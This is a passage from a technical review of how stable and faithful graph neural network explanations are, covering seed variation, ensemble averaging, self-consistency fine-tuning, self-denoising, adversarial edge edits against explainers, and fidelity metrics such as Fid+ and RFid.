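Both runs found the motif, but the unneeded edges they disagree on can mislead a user who does not know which five of the ten edges matter. A chemist who receives one explanation from one run might spend time modifying a part of the molecule that has no effect on the prediction. The extra edges also reach the classifier, which may have learned to use them even though the label could be predicted without them.

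### Different evidence for the same label

Two runs can also disagree because their models rely on different parts of the graph, as they might with the two nitro groups of dinitrobenzene. If either the NO2 or the NH2 group in nitroaniline is enough for the label "mutagenic", one model may learn to rely mainly on NO2 and another on NH2. Removing redundancy would not make their explanations agree.

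Changing the size of the selection can help to tell the two cases apart. Suppose the 25-edge graph contains two separate five-edge motifs, A and B, each sufficient for the label. One run selects A and five other edges at random, while the other selects B and five others at random. Their overlap is about 0.21 on average, because each run picks up a few edges of the other's motif by chance. If each run selects only its motif, the overlap drops to 0, whereas in the example with one motif the same change raised it from 0.45 to 1. Researchers could therefore reduce the selection gradually and record whether the overlap rises or falls.

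Researchers could also delete the edges that only one run selected and check the predictions. If the edges are redundant, neither model's prediction should change. If the first model relies on motif A and the second on motif B, deleting A should change only the first model's prediction. But a model that has learned both motifs may rely on the remaining one, so an unchanged prediction is weaker evidence than a changed one.

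The benchmarks used by Tai and colleagues are better suited to finding redundancy than alternative evidence. Each graph in BA-2Motifs has one motif, and almost all runs find it. Benzene is less clear because a molecule may contain several benzene rings, any one of which is enough for the label. SMGNN had its largest distance on Benzene and an AUC of only 84.4, so part of the disagreement concerned how edges in the rings ranked against other edges. Redundancy is a well-supported cause of disagreement on datasets with one motif per graph, but it may account for less of it where several patterns predict the same label.

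A study of driving scenes suggests that alternative evidence is common elsewhere. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) represent each scene as a graph of objects and their relations, and train many models, including GNNs, to predict the action taken. They find that explanations of the same prediction differ between models with similar accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem and not merely a fault of the explanation methods. If so, a better penalty or a longer training run would not remove it.

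### Averaging the explanations of several models

To remedy this, Tai and colleagues use an explanation ensemble. They train several models, usually five, from different seeds and average their scores for each edge. Suppose all five models give a nitrogen–oxygen bond a score of about 0.95, while one gives a ring bond 0.9 and the other four give it 0.1. The averages are about 0.95 and 0.26. In the explanation from the model that gave the ring bond 0.9, the two bonds would have looked almost equally important.

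For SMGNN, averaging reduced the distance to between 48% and 53% of its original size on all three datasets in the table above. This is close to the 45% expected if the scores vary independently between runs, because averaging five runs would then reduce the typical difference by a factor of √5. Averaging also raised the AUC on Benzene from 84.4 to 91.4, so some of the edges whose high scores it lowered had been ranked above parts of the motif.

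This agreement does not show that the differences removed by averaging were redundant edges. The averages would converge at about the same rate if each run's explanation contained one of two equally predictive motifs at random. Comparing ensembles also requires many models, because ensembles that share members will agree partly for that reason. Ten trained models make only two non-overlapping ensembles of five.

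Averaging over five models takes about 400% more computation than using one, and even after training, every new graph has to pass through all five extractors. Self-consistency tuning is about five times faster than averaging and reduced SMGNN's seed distance further. Self-denoising, which lowers the scores of edges that change on a second pass, adds only 4–6% to the computation. Tai and colleagues found that applying it before averaging generally gave better explanations than averaging alone, so the five models must share some errors that averaging cannot remove.

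Averaging does not remove errors that all five models share. If the training data contain a strong shortcut, such as the correlation between base and motif in Spurious-Motif, all five may learn to use it. They would then give the base high scores, and its average score would also be high. Agreement between seeds shows that training tends to produce this explanation from these data, but the selected edges may not be what determines the label in the world.

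An ensemble explanation may also fail to describe any member of the ensemble. Suppose three models rely on the NO2 group in nitroaniline and give its bonds scores of 0.95 and the NH2 group's bond 0.05, while two other models do the reverse. The averages, 0.59 for NO2 and 0.41 for NH2, suggest a model that uses both groups and relies slightly more on NO2, but none of the five models does this. Someone who uses one of them for predictions would be misled about what it relies on, although the average might be a reasonable guide to which groups are informative in the dataset.

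The problem is smaller if all the models use the same evidence and differ only in their extra edges, because the average is then close to what they have in common. But no model made its original prediction from the averaged scores, so the usual tests of faithfulness do not apply directly. Those tests check whether a model makes the same prediction when given only its own explanation, but the averaged explanation comes from five models.

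Tai, Zhou and colleagues address both the extra computation and this mismatch in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*. They train an ensemble and then distil it, training a single model to reproduce what the ensemble agrees on. The single model needs only one extractor at prediction time, although training still requires the whole ensemble. Researchers can test its explanation in the usual way. The distilled model has a seed of its own, so a fair test of its stability would distil several models, each from a separate ensemble. Models distilled from the same ensemble have the same target and should agree more for that reason alone.

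An older approach avoids training several models. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), which predates most subgraph-selecting GNNs, found that both attention weights and gradient-based explanations differed between seeds in classifiers for text and medical data. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training made the gradient-based explanations more consistent. Because this method averages weights instead of explanations, it produces one network that makes its own predictions.

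### Seeds in post-hoc explainers

With a post-hoc explainer, researchers can hold the GNN fixed and change only the explainer's seed. Any difference between the selected subgraphs then comes from the explainer, since the GNN uses the same evidence each time.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, measured how much explanations vary between runs on Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset in which small grids hang from a tree. They ran each explainer five times and computed the mean structural Hamming distance between the runs' six top-scoring edges. Their remedy, alignment, changes the explainer's objective so that the selected subgraph must both preserve the GNN's label and produce embeddings similar to those of the full graph. The version tested here compares the embeddings by their distances to a set of reference points called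 anchors.

| Explainer | Distance, original | Distance, with alignment | Overlap, original | Overlap, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 4.39 | 2.21 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| PGExplainer | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The overlaps are the Jaccard values that correspond to these mean distances if each edge counts once. PGExplainer was probably more stable because it trains one network to explain all the graphs, whereas GNNExplainer starts over for each graph.

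Part of GNNExplainer's instability may come from keeping only the top six edges when the motif, a three-by-three grid, has 12. If two runs each chose six grid edges at random, they would share three on average and have an average distance of 6. GNNExplainer's distance of 4.39 could therefore occur even if every edge it selected were in the grid.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, attribute the instability to the explainers' objective. Several subgraphs can lead to the same label, so an objective based only on the label does not distinguish between them. In their example, a GNN classifies a film review as positive. The review says the film will win some hearts but no Academy Awards. GNNExplainer selects the words about winning hearts on one run and "win academy awards" on another. Both phrases sound positive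 on their own, so both preserve the label.

The second phrase is a poor explanation because removing the negation changed its meaning. Zhao and colleagues distinguish this problem from the problem of fragments unlike the training graphs. Alignment can help with both, because it favours a subgraph that the GNN processes much as it processes the full graph. Unfamiliar fragments should be less of a problem for subgraph-selecting GNNs, but their main loss also does little to distinguish between subgraphs that predict the label.

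In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) changed the seed of the GNN as well. They trained three types of GNN to distinguish between kinds of random graph. One task was to separate graphs with randomly placed edges from graphs with a few highly connected hubs. The node features were structural measures such as the number of neighbours and how many of those neighbours are connected to each other. All the GNNs reached perfect accuracy, but GNNExplainer's importance values for the features varied substantially with the seed, the type of GNN and its settings.

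The importance values also often conflicted with theory. They did not reliably reflect known differences between the two kinds of graph in this task, the clearest of which is how many neighbours their nodes have. The study cannot fully separate two possible causes: retraining may have produced GNNs that rely on different features, several of which carry overlapping information, or GNNExplainer may have described similar GNNs differently. Because the study concerns node features, it does not measure the stability of selected edges.

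The number of seeds a study uses limits what it can conclude about stability. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* bases its main curves on single runs of a random search and estimates the noise by repeating the search on 20 graphs per dataset. The text lists three seeds for this repeat, but the table captions list five. According to the paper, a standard deviation from so few runs indicates only an order of magnitude. With three runs and normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times that value. With ten runs, as in Tai and colleagues' experiments, it extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

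## Small changes to the graph and repeated passes

An explanation can change even when the model isn't retrained. To test input stability, researchers keep the trained model fixed and add or remove a few edges or add noise to the node features. If the prediction stays the same, they compare the explanations from before and after the change.

### What counts as a changed explanation

Stability figures are hard to compare across studies because different measures of the same change can differ widely. Suppose a model's top three bonds in nitrobenzene are the ones around the nitrogen, and after a small change to the molecule, a ring bond overtakes the carbon–nitrogen bond to enter the top three. One of the three original bonds has gone, a change of 33%, and the Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Some studies instead treat the original top bonds as the correct answer and compute the AUC of the new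 scores. Of the 18 possible pairs of an original top bond and one of the other bonds, 17 are still in the right order, so the AUC is 0.94.

A changed explanation is a fault only if the model still reaches its prediction in the same way. Adding an NH2 group to nitrobenzene gives nitroaniline. Suppose a GNN predicts that both molecules are mutagenic, but the explanation moves from the NO2 group to the NH2 group. The new explanation is faithful if the GNN now relies on the NH2 group, but wrong if it still relies on the NO2 group.

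Testers require an unchanged prediction to rule out the clearest cases of changed reasoning. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) objects to an earlier attack that altered predictions and explanations together, because the altered graph may be inherently different from the original. But an unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since the same output does not guarantee that a GNN processed two inputs in the same way, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues point out in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation*. To check the nitroaniline case, a tester could delete the NO2 group. If the prediction then changes, the GNN still relied on that group and the explanation missed it.

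### Random changes and worst-case changes

In an early experiment, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) randomly perturbed node features and added or deleted edges, keeping only altered graphs with the same prediction. It treated the top eight edges of the original explanation as the correct answer and computed the AUC of the edge scores on the altered graphs, averaged over ten runs. GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets. Its AUC was well below 1 even without noise, because it gives different explanations on different runs. PGExplainer did better, especially on Mutagenicity, where many molecules share structures such as carbon rings. Bajaj and colleagues' own explainer did best. It derives explanations from decision boundaries that many similar graphs share, which makes it less likely to fit the noise in a single graph.

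*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the most damaging changes to the graph rather than adding random noise. The attacker may add or delete two edges, but may not delete any edge in the original explanation. The GNN's prediction must remain correct, and the distribution of the number of neighbours per node must stay almost the same. The stronger of the paper's two attacks estimates how each possible edit would affect the explainer's optimisation and chooses the edits that should most reduce the scores of the original explanatory edges. It then tries different splits between additions and deletions and keeps the most damaging one.

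The table gives the average percentage of the original explanatory edges that dropped out. OGBN-Products is a large network of products that customers buy together.

| Explainer | MUTAG, random edits | MUTAG, worst-case edits | OGBN-Products, random edits | OGBN-Products, worst-case edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6 | 64.8 | 21.1 | 42.2 |
| PGExplainer | 44.7 | 64.8 | 7.7 | 36.1 |
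| GSAT | 26.1 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 31.9 |

For GNNExplainer, some of the change under random edits may be the run-to-run variation that Bajaj and colleagues saw even with no noise added. The MUTAG figures are also hard to interpret because the molecules are small. Two edits to nitrobenzene would affect more than a fifth of its bonds, and a chemist would call the result a different compound. This objection is weaker for the product network, where the worst-case edits still displaced about a third or more of the edges.

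The attacks did more damage when the explanation contained fewer edges. They also affected explainers they had not targeted. On MUTAG, the edited graphs displaced 53.5% of the edges chosen by a simple gradient-based explainer, compared with 17.7% for random edits. Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a social network in which a GNN flags a malicious user. If that user adds links to a few ordinary users, the prediction may stay the same while the explanation changes to highlight those links, casting suspicion on the ordinary users.

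*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (September 2026) includes stability in its search for an explanation. Its method generates altered copies of the graph by random walks, keeps the copies most similar to the original, and explains each one. It then favours an explanation of the original graph that resembles those of the copies. Under one similarity measure, its explanations were more stable than those of SubgraphX, an older search method, at every size on all three datasets tested. Under another, SubgraphX was more stable on one dataset.

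However, its stability score measures more than agreement. The score multiplies each similarity by a reward for the fidelity of the copy's explanation (a measure of its effect on the prediction) and for containing familiar motifs. If two copies each have a similarity of 0.5, raising both rewards from 1 to 2 raises the score from 1 to 2, although the explanations agree no better. The paper warns that a stable explanation need not be faithful when a dataset has several substructures that distinguish the classes.

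### How far the results carry over

These experiments all concern post-hoc explanation, including those with GSAT. Li and colleagues list GSAT among explainers for a trained GCN, a standard GNN, and require the GCN's prediction to stay the same. The results therefore do not show how often GSAT changes its selection when it predicts from its own mask.

A post-hoc explainer has no influence on the GNN, so its explanation can change even when how the GNN makes its prediction does not. In a subgraph-selecting GNN, a changed selection changes the classifier's input, so the new explanation may accurately describe a model that is itself sensitive to small changes. The classifier may still rely on the same evidence, however, if it ignores the edges whose scores changed.

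Built-in selection avoids GNNExplainer's run-to-run variation if the trained extractor draws no random numbers, because it then gives the same graph the same scores every time.

The extractor's limited range also protects the explanation from some edits. With two rounds of message passing, attaching a carbon to the far end of the nitrobenzene ring cannot change the scores of the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, unless the extractor has a virtual node or normalises its lists over the whole graph. Under hard top-k, the selection could still change if another bond's score rose above the lowest selected score. Edits close to the motif can change its scores directly, so worst-case fragility probably does carry over, but the table above does not show how large it is.

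### Feeding the selection back

A self-consistency test uses the model's own explanation to change the input for a second pass. A soft mask keeps all the edges but changes the weights of their messages.

In their study of the causes of self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues measure the discrepancy between the two masks with measures such as the mean absolute difference. Suppose that on the second pass, the score of the carbon–nitrogen bond in nitrobenzene falls from 0.60 to 0.42, the score of each of the six ring bonds falls from 0.10 to 0.04, and the scores of the nitrogen–oxygen bonds don't change. The differences add up to 0.54, so the mean over nine bonds is 0.06.

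All four models tested were self-inconsistent. On BA-2Motifs, the scores of motif edges hardly changed, and most of the change came from a subset of the other edges. The earlier work on redundancy had found that models trained from different seeds also differ mainly on edges outside the motif.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Tai and colleagues connect this test to faithfulness in the paper that introduced it. They define a faithful explanation as one that preserves the prediction when the model receives only the explanation, and write the link as

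f(G_s) = f(G) ⟹ h(G) = h(G_s)

where f is the whole model, h the extractor and G_s the selected subgraph. The reasoning is that if the selection contains what drives the prediction, the extractor should find the same thing when it looks again.

Getting the same prediction on both passes does not guarantee the same explanation, because a classifier can give the same answer for different selections. A model that drops the carbon–nitrogen bond from its selection on the second pass might still predict "mutagenic" both times. Tai and colleagues' own results include such a case on BA-2Motifs, where GSAT's predicted class never changed when the model received only its explanation, yet some of its edge scores differed between passes.

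A stricter definition of faithfulness requires the extractor to select the same subgraph whatever happens to the rest of the graph. Removing the rest then cannot change the selection, so a second pass on the subgraph alone selects the same subgraph. Requiring only that the subgraph preserve the prediction is much weaker and does not guarantee this.

Conversely, for most of these models, if the second mask equals the first, the prediction must stay the same, because the classifier receives the same weighted graph both times. CAL is an exception because its final prediction in effect uses the full graph. The argument also assumes that the second mask replaces the first. If the software multiplied the two masks instead, an edge scored 0.60 in both would have a weight of 0.36 on the second pass. When the masks are only nearly equal, a prediction close to the boundary between two classes can still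 flip.

Training a model to be self-consistent is therefore a reasonable way to make its explanations preserve its predictions. This relies on self-consistency implying that the predictions are preserved, which is the reverse of the implication shown by the arrow.

### Training the two masks to agree

Tai and colleagues first train a model in the usual way. They then freeze the GNN that produces the node lists and continue training the extractor's scoring network and the classifier, with an extra loss:

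L_SC = |G_s(1) − G_s(2)|

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the first and second scores. In the nitrobenzene example it would be 0.54.

This fine-tuning greatly reduced the differences between seeds, as the comparison of training runs showed. It also helped the explanations preserve predictions. On Benzene, the share of graphs whose predicted class changed when the model received only its explanation fell from 2.07% to 0.97% for SMGNN and from 1.80% to 0.74% for GSAT. Motif AUC rose for both models.

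The fine-tuning alone does not make explanations small. On Mutagenicity, SMGNN's average edge score fell from 0.21 to 0.10, but GSAT's rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47. After tuning, GAT's explanations covered nearly the whole molecule and preserved every prediction, as any explanation that kept the whole molecule would. When Tai and colleagues added a size penalty to GAT, its results became identical to SMGNN's, because in their setup SMGNN is GAT with that penalty.

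A third-party summary of the paper by Tai and colleagues attributes this behaviour to the sigmoid, which flattens towards 0 and 1. A score near 0.5 stays within 0.02 of that value only if the sigmoid's input moves by no more than about 0.08, whereas a score of 0.99 stays within 0.02 if the input falls by up to 1.1 or rises by any amount. Scores near 0 or 1 are therefore the most likely to agree between passes. The classification loss pushes the scores of useful edges towards 1, and the size penalty determines whether the other scores settle near 0.

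### Multiplying the masks

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, also feed GSAT's mask back, but use the second pass to change the explanation. They multiply each new score by the old one:

Z(t) = Z(t−1) × F(G masked by Z(t−1))

Here F is the extractor, and Z(t) is the mask after t passes. An edge that scores 0.95 on each of three passes ends with a mask value of 0.86, while an edge that scores 0.60 each time ends with 0.22. Mask values can only fall, and they fall quickly for edges with moderate scores, even if the extractor scores those edges the same way every time.

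The table gives the motif AUC on Spurious-Motif with GIN, using two passes.

| b | GSAT | With feedback | With feedback and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 84.4 |
| 0.7 | 74.1 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.9 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 80.1 |

The GSAT figures match those from Miao and colleagues' original ten runs, while the new results average four runs, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the method. Feedback changed accuracy by less than 1.3 percentage points in all three settings. When Cai and colleagues let each new mask replace the old one, the results stayed flat or declined, so the benefit comes more from multiplying the masks than from the second pass.

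Results on real molecules were mixed. With GIN, the prediction score on MolBACE, a drug-discovery dataset, fell from 73.8 to 68.3 with feedback and to 61.8 after fine-tuning. The apparent rise from 77.6 to 96.9 on MolHIV is doubtful because the two numbers may be different measures. Roughly 97% of the molecules in the test set are inactive, so a model that always predicts "inactive" would be about 97% accurate.

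Their fine-tuning penalises differences between successive masks, and they prove that some optimal sequence of masks is the same at every pass. The proof assumes that the extractor can produce any sequence of falling masks. It does not show that training will find a consistent sequence, or that consistent masks are generally good. The two groups also define "consistent" differently. If an edge first scores 0.60, Tai and colleagues want its second score to be 0.60, while Cai and colleagues want the product of the two scores to stay at 0.60, so the second score has to be 1. The two conditions coincide only for masks made of zeros and ones.

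### Why some scores shift

In May 2026, Tai and colleagues proposed that message passing is the direct cause of self-inconsistency. Masking changes the weight of each neighbour's message, which changes the node lists the extractor uses to compute its scores.

In the soft-mask example for nitrobenzene, masking changed the nitrogen's list after one layer from (1, 1, 2) to (0.60, 1, 1.89) and the adjacent ring carbon's list from (3, 1, 0) to (1.2, 0.6, 0), a much larger change. The scores of the bonds around that carbon are more likely to shift than those of the nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

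Tai and colleagues propose that only some edges are sensitive because training sorts edges into three groups. Some edges have a positive signal of their own, which comes from their end nodes and keeps their scores high. Others have a negative signal that keeps their scores low. The rest, the context-driven edges, have no signal of their own, so their scores depend on what surrounds them.

The size penalty affects the sorting. When it is weak, the model can leave many unneeded edges without a signal. A stronger penalty favours giving them a negative signal, and if it is too strong, even motif edges lose their positive one. Tai and colleagues support this with a bound on the total score the model can assign within its budget, but the bound is loose. If the model has to stay within that budget with at least 80% probability, the bound counts each context-driven edge as adding at least 1 to the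 total, and 1 is the highest score an edge can have.

Tai and colleagues tested SMGNN on BA-2Motifs by comparing each edge's change in score with the average change of its neighbouring edges. Under weak penalties, the two were more strongly correlated for edges outside the motif than for motif edges. The correlation for motif edges rose with the penalty, and under the strongest penalty (β = 1) it could exceed the correlation for other edges. The important motif edges thus became unstable at the same penalty that cut accuracy from 95–97% to 81%.

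This pattern fits the hypothesis, but simpler explanations could also produce it. Neighbouring edges share an end node, so their scores partly depend on the same list and should tend to change together. The sigmoid also shrinks changes in high scores. Raising its input from 4 to 5 moves the score from 0.98 to 0.99, while raising it from 0 to 1 moves the score from 0.50 to 0.73. A strong penalty pulls motif edges away from the flat part of the curve, which would make them look less stable even if they had never had a special signal. Finally, motif edges are often next to other motif edges, whose high weights preserve much of their surroundings.

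Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the three groups from how edges behave and have no causal proof. A more direct test would hold the features of an edge's end nodes fixed, change the edge's surroundings, and compare both the scores and the inputs to the sigmoid.

### Self-denoising

Whatever the exact cause, a score that changes on the second pass is a warning about that edge. Tai and colleagues use it to correct explanations without retraining. Their method, self-denoising, computes

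new score = max(0, (1 − η × |m1 − m2|) × m1)

where m1 and m2 are the edge's scores on the first and second passes and η sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a ring bond scores 0.70 on the first pass and 0.30 on the second. With η = 1, its new score is (1 − 0.40) × 0.70 = 0.42. If the carbon–nitrogen bond goes from 0.60 to 0.55, its new score is (1 − 0.05) × 0.60 = 0.57. The ring bond now ranks below the carbon–nitrogen bond, as it would for any η above 0.4. The correction never raises a score, so an edge that goes from 0.30 to 0.70 ends up at 0.18 with η = 1.

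With GIN, self-denoising raised the motif AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points, for 4–6% more computation. The gains were largest on Benzene, where there was most room for improvement:

| Model | Original AUC | Self-denoising | Self-consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 | 87.4 | 85.1 |
| CAL | 77.6 | 79.1 | 88.7 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
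| GSAT | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.8 |

Most gains on BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity were below half a point. With two other GNNs in place of GIN, GSAT's AUC on BA-2Motifs fell very slightly. Fine-tuning usually gave better explanations than self-denoising, but it requires further training and a size penalty for GAT.

A higher AUC makes the explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If the model made its prediction with the ring bond at a weight of 0.70, showing the user 0.42 understates the weight the classifier received. The mismatch disappears if the classifier predicts again from the corrected scores, but those scores differ from the inputs it was trained on. Tai and colleagues therefore retrained only the classifier for ten passes through the data, which raised accuracy in all 16 cases, by up to 8 percentage points. They chose η by the retrained classifier's accuracy on validation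 data and found that values of 0.5 or 1 usually work well. If η is too large, the correction also suppresses motif edges that are only mildly unstable.

Self-denoising cannot detect an edge whose score is wrong in the same way on both passes. Azzolin and colleagues show that explanations can be entirely unrelated to how a model infers its labels, and such explanations can be self-consistent. In their red-and-blue example, suppose the extractor still keeps whichever of the green and violet nodes is present when given a graph with no red or blue nodes. Given only the green node, it selects that node again. The two masks match and the prediction stays the same, so self-denoising leaves the scores unchanged, even though the explanation omits the red and blue nodes that decided the label.

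## How faithfulness is tested and where the tests go wrong

Recolouring enough red nodes blue shows that the red-and-blue model's explanation is unfaithful, which a second pass doesn't show. The prediction changes even though the green node that the model outputs as its explanation is still there. Tests of faithfulness rely on changing the graph in ways like this.

An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same however the rest of the graph is changed. It is necessary if removing or altering it changes the prediction. Nobody can try every possible change, so each test tries only some of them.

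| Test | Change to the graph | Effect on the output if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Remove everything but the subgraph | Small |
| Fid+ | Remove the subgraph | Large |
| RFid− | Delete random edges outside the subgraph | Small |
| RFid+ | Delete random edges inside the subgraph | Large |
| Suf | Swap the rest for part of another graph, or delete random edges from it | Small |
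| Nec | Delete a fixed number of edges inside the subgraph | Large |

### Keeping the subgraph or removing it

Fid− and Fid+ (fidelity minus and plus) are the most common tests:

Fid− = P(y | G) − P(y | G_s)

Fid+ = P(y | G) − P(y | G without G_s)

Here P(y | G) is the probability the model gives label y for graph G, and G_s is the explanation. Testers average both differences over many graphs.

Suppose a model's probability of "mutagenic" is σ(2n − 2), where n is the number of nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Nitrobenzene has two, so its probability is 0.88. With one such bond it would be 0.50, and with none 0.12.

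| Explanation | P with the explanation alone | P without the explanation | Fid− | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Three ring bonds | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0 |
| All nine bonds | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |

An explanation that selects the whole molecule scores as well as one that selects only the two bonds that matter, even when the tests are combined. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is 0.86 for both explanations.

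Some studies record only whether the predicted class is still correct, so a fall in its probability from 0.88 to 0.55 counts as no change. With a subgraph-selecting GNN, the tester also has to pass the cut-down graph through the extractor again. If the selected subgraph went straight to the classifier of a model with strict hard selection, the classifier would receive the same input as before, and Fid− would be 0 whatever the extractor had selected.

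### Graphs unlike any in the training data

The main difficulty, which Miao and colleagues raised against post-hoc explainers, is that a cut-down graph may not resemble any graph in the model's training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where the NO2 group has only two bonds and is much smaller than a whole molecule.

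Suppose a model gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.88 and the nitro group alone 0.30. The ring may be part of the evidence, or the model may rely entirely on the nitro group but respond erratically to a graph of three atoms. Fid−, the drop in probability, is 0.58 in both cases. Fid+ can mislead too, because deleting a subgraph that the model never used may leave an unusual graph and change the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester without access to the model or the data distribution cannot tell whether a prediction changed because evidence was removed or because the remaining graph was unusual.

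Built-in selection only partly avoids this problem, because the extractor, which trained on whole graphs, has to score the cut-down graph as well.

Christiansen and colleagues dealt with the problem in 2023 by comparing each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. The table shows their results for GISST, the model they tested that is closest to the extractor-and-classifier design. Each result is the share of graphs for which the change affected whether the prediction was correct, averaged over five runs. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. BaMS contains synthetic graphs labelled by whether they contain exactly two of three motifs.

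| Dataset | Fid−, GISST | Fid−, random | Fid+, GISST | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| BaMS | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

On BBBP, random subgraphs did better than the selected ones on both tests. On BA-2Motifs, the selected subgraphs had a Fid+ of 0.51, compared with 0.52 for random subgraphs. GISST's results varied by up to 0.25 between runs, so few of these differences are reliable.

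Another model, PIGNN, compares the graph with learned examples called prototypes. One version classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly, but its explanations failed both tests. Keeping only the explanation changed the outcome for 59% of graphs, and removing it changed the outcome for 1%, so the evidence was evidently outside the explanation. For random subgraphs, both figures were 50% in every run. This would happen if the model put every randomly cut graph in the same class, in which case the figures would reflect how it handles damaged graphs more than which edges it uses.

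Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype models may be faithful to their prototypes but lose this faithfulness when they translate a prototype into edges. That would not explain GISST's results, because GISST has no prototypes.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, score an explanation's ranking of edges against a random ranking. They delete edges one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the prediction changes or they reach a limit. They also delete the same number of edges in random order. The score, called pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has reduced the output more than the random order has.

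One study generated about two million explanations with eight post-hoc explainers. Several widely used methods were highly stable but scored poorly on pertinence. Stability here means only that repeated runs on the same graph and model agreed.

Deleting random edges as a baseline only partly controls for the effect of giving the model an unusual graph. Random edges are usually scattered, whereas an explanation is often one connected piece, so the two deletions may not leave equally unusual graphs.

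### Deleting a few edges at a time

Zheng and colleagues propose making smaller changes to the graph. Their robust fidelity scores, RFid− and RFid+, use the same differences in probability as Fid− and Fid+, but delete each edge with a probability of 0.1 and average over 50 draws. A deletion probability of 1 would give the ordinary Fid scores. A probability of 0 would avoid giving the model unfamiliar graphs, but every explanation would then score 0.

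For the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the example, RFid+ is 0.08 instead of 0.76, because 81% of draws delete neither bond. RFid scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same deletion probability.

To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues made artificial explanations of known quality by deleting some edges from the ground-truth motif and adding some from outside it. They then computed the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits. Ideally, the correlation would be −1 for the "plus" scores and 1 for the "minus" scores.

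| GNN and dataset | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The correlations for the robust scores were nearly perfect in seven of the eight combinations tested, while those for the ordinary scores sometimes had the wrong sign. But Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges fixed when computing each correlation, because fidelity scores ignore an explanation's size. The experiment therefore shows that RFid detects missing motif edges, but leaves open whether it detects superfluous edges.

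The check also assumes that the GNN uses the motif. With GIN on Tree-Grid, all the scores ranked the explanations in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. The Fid+ ranking was reversed, which means that deleting more motif edges raised the probability of the correct label. The scores may therefore have been accurate for a GNN that did not use the motif to predict that label.

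Their theoretical argument assumes that the chance of a GNN agreeing with the best possible classifier is (1/(d + 1))^δ, where d is the number of edges separating the graph from the nearest typical one. With δ = 0.1, this chance is 0.93 for a graph one edge away and 0.74 for one 20 edges away. Real GNNs might not degrade this smoothly, because losing a single bond can split a molecule in two.

*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) slightly changes features and edge weights instead of using deletions, and measures how well an explanation predicts the GNN's response. This shows how sensitive the GNN is near the original graph, which may differ from the effect of removing an edge completely.

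*GInX-Eval* fine-tunes the GNN on graphs with edges deleted so that such graphs are no longer out of distribution, but this produces a different GNN. If the new GNN's accuracy falls, the deleted edges held information that the remaining edges lack. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the original GNN may still have relied on the deleted edges, since the new one may have learned to use others.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

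Azzolin and colleagues, in their 2025 study of faithfulness, put all these tests into one form:

Suf = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) when G′ keeps the subgraph and changes the rest

Nec = average of d(f(G), f(G′)) when G′ keeps the rest and changes the subgraph

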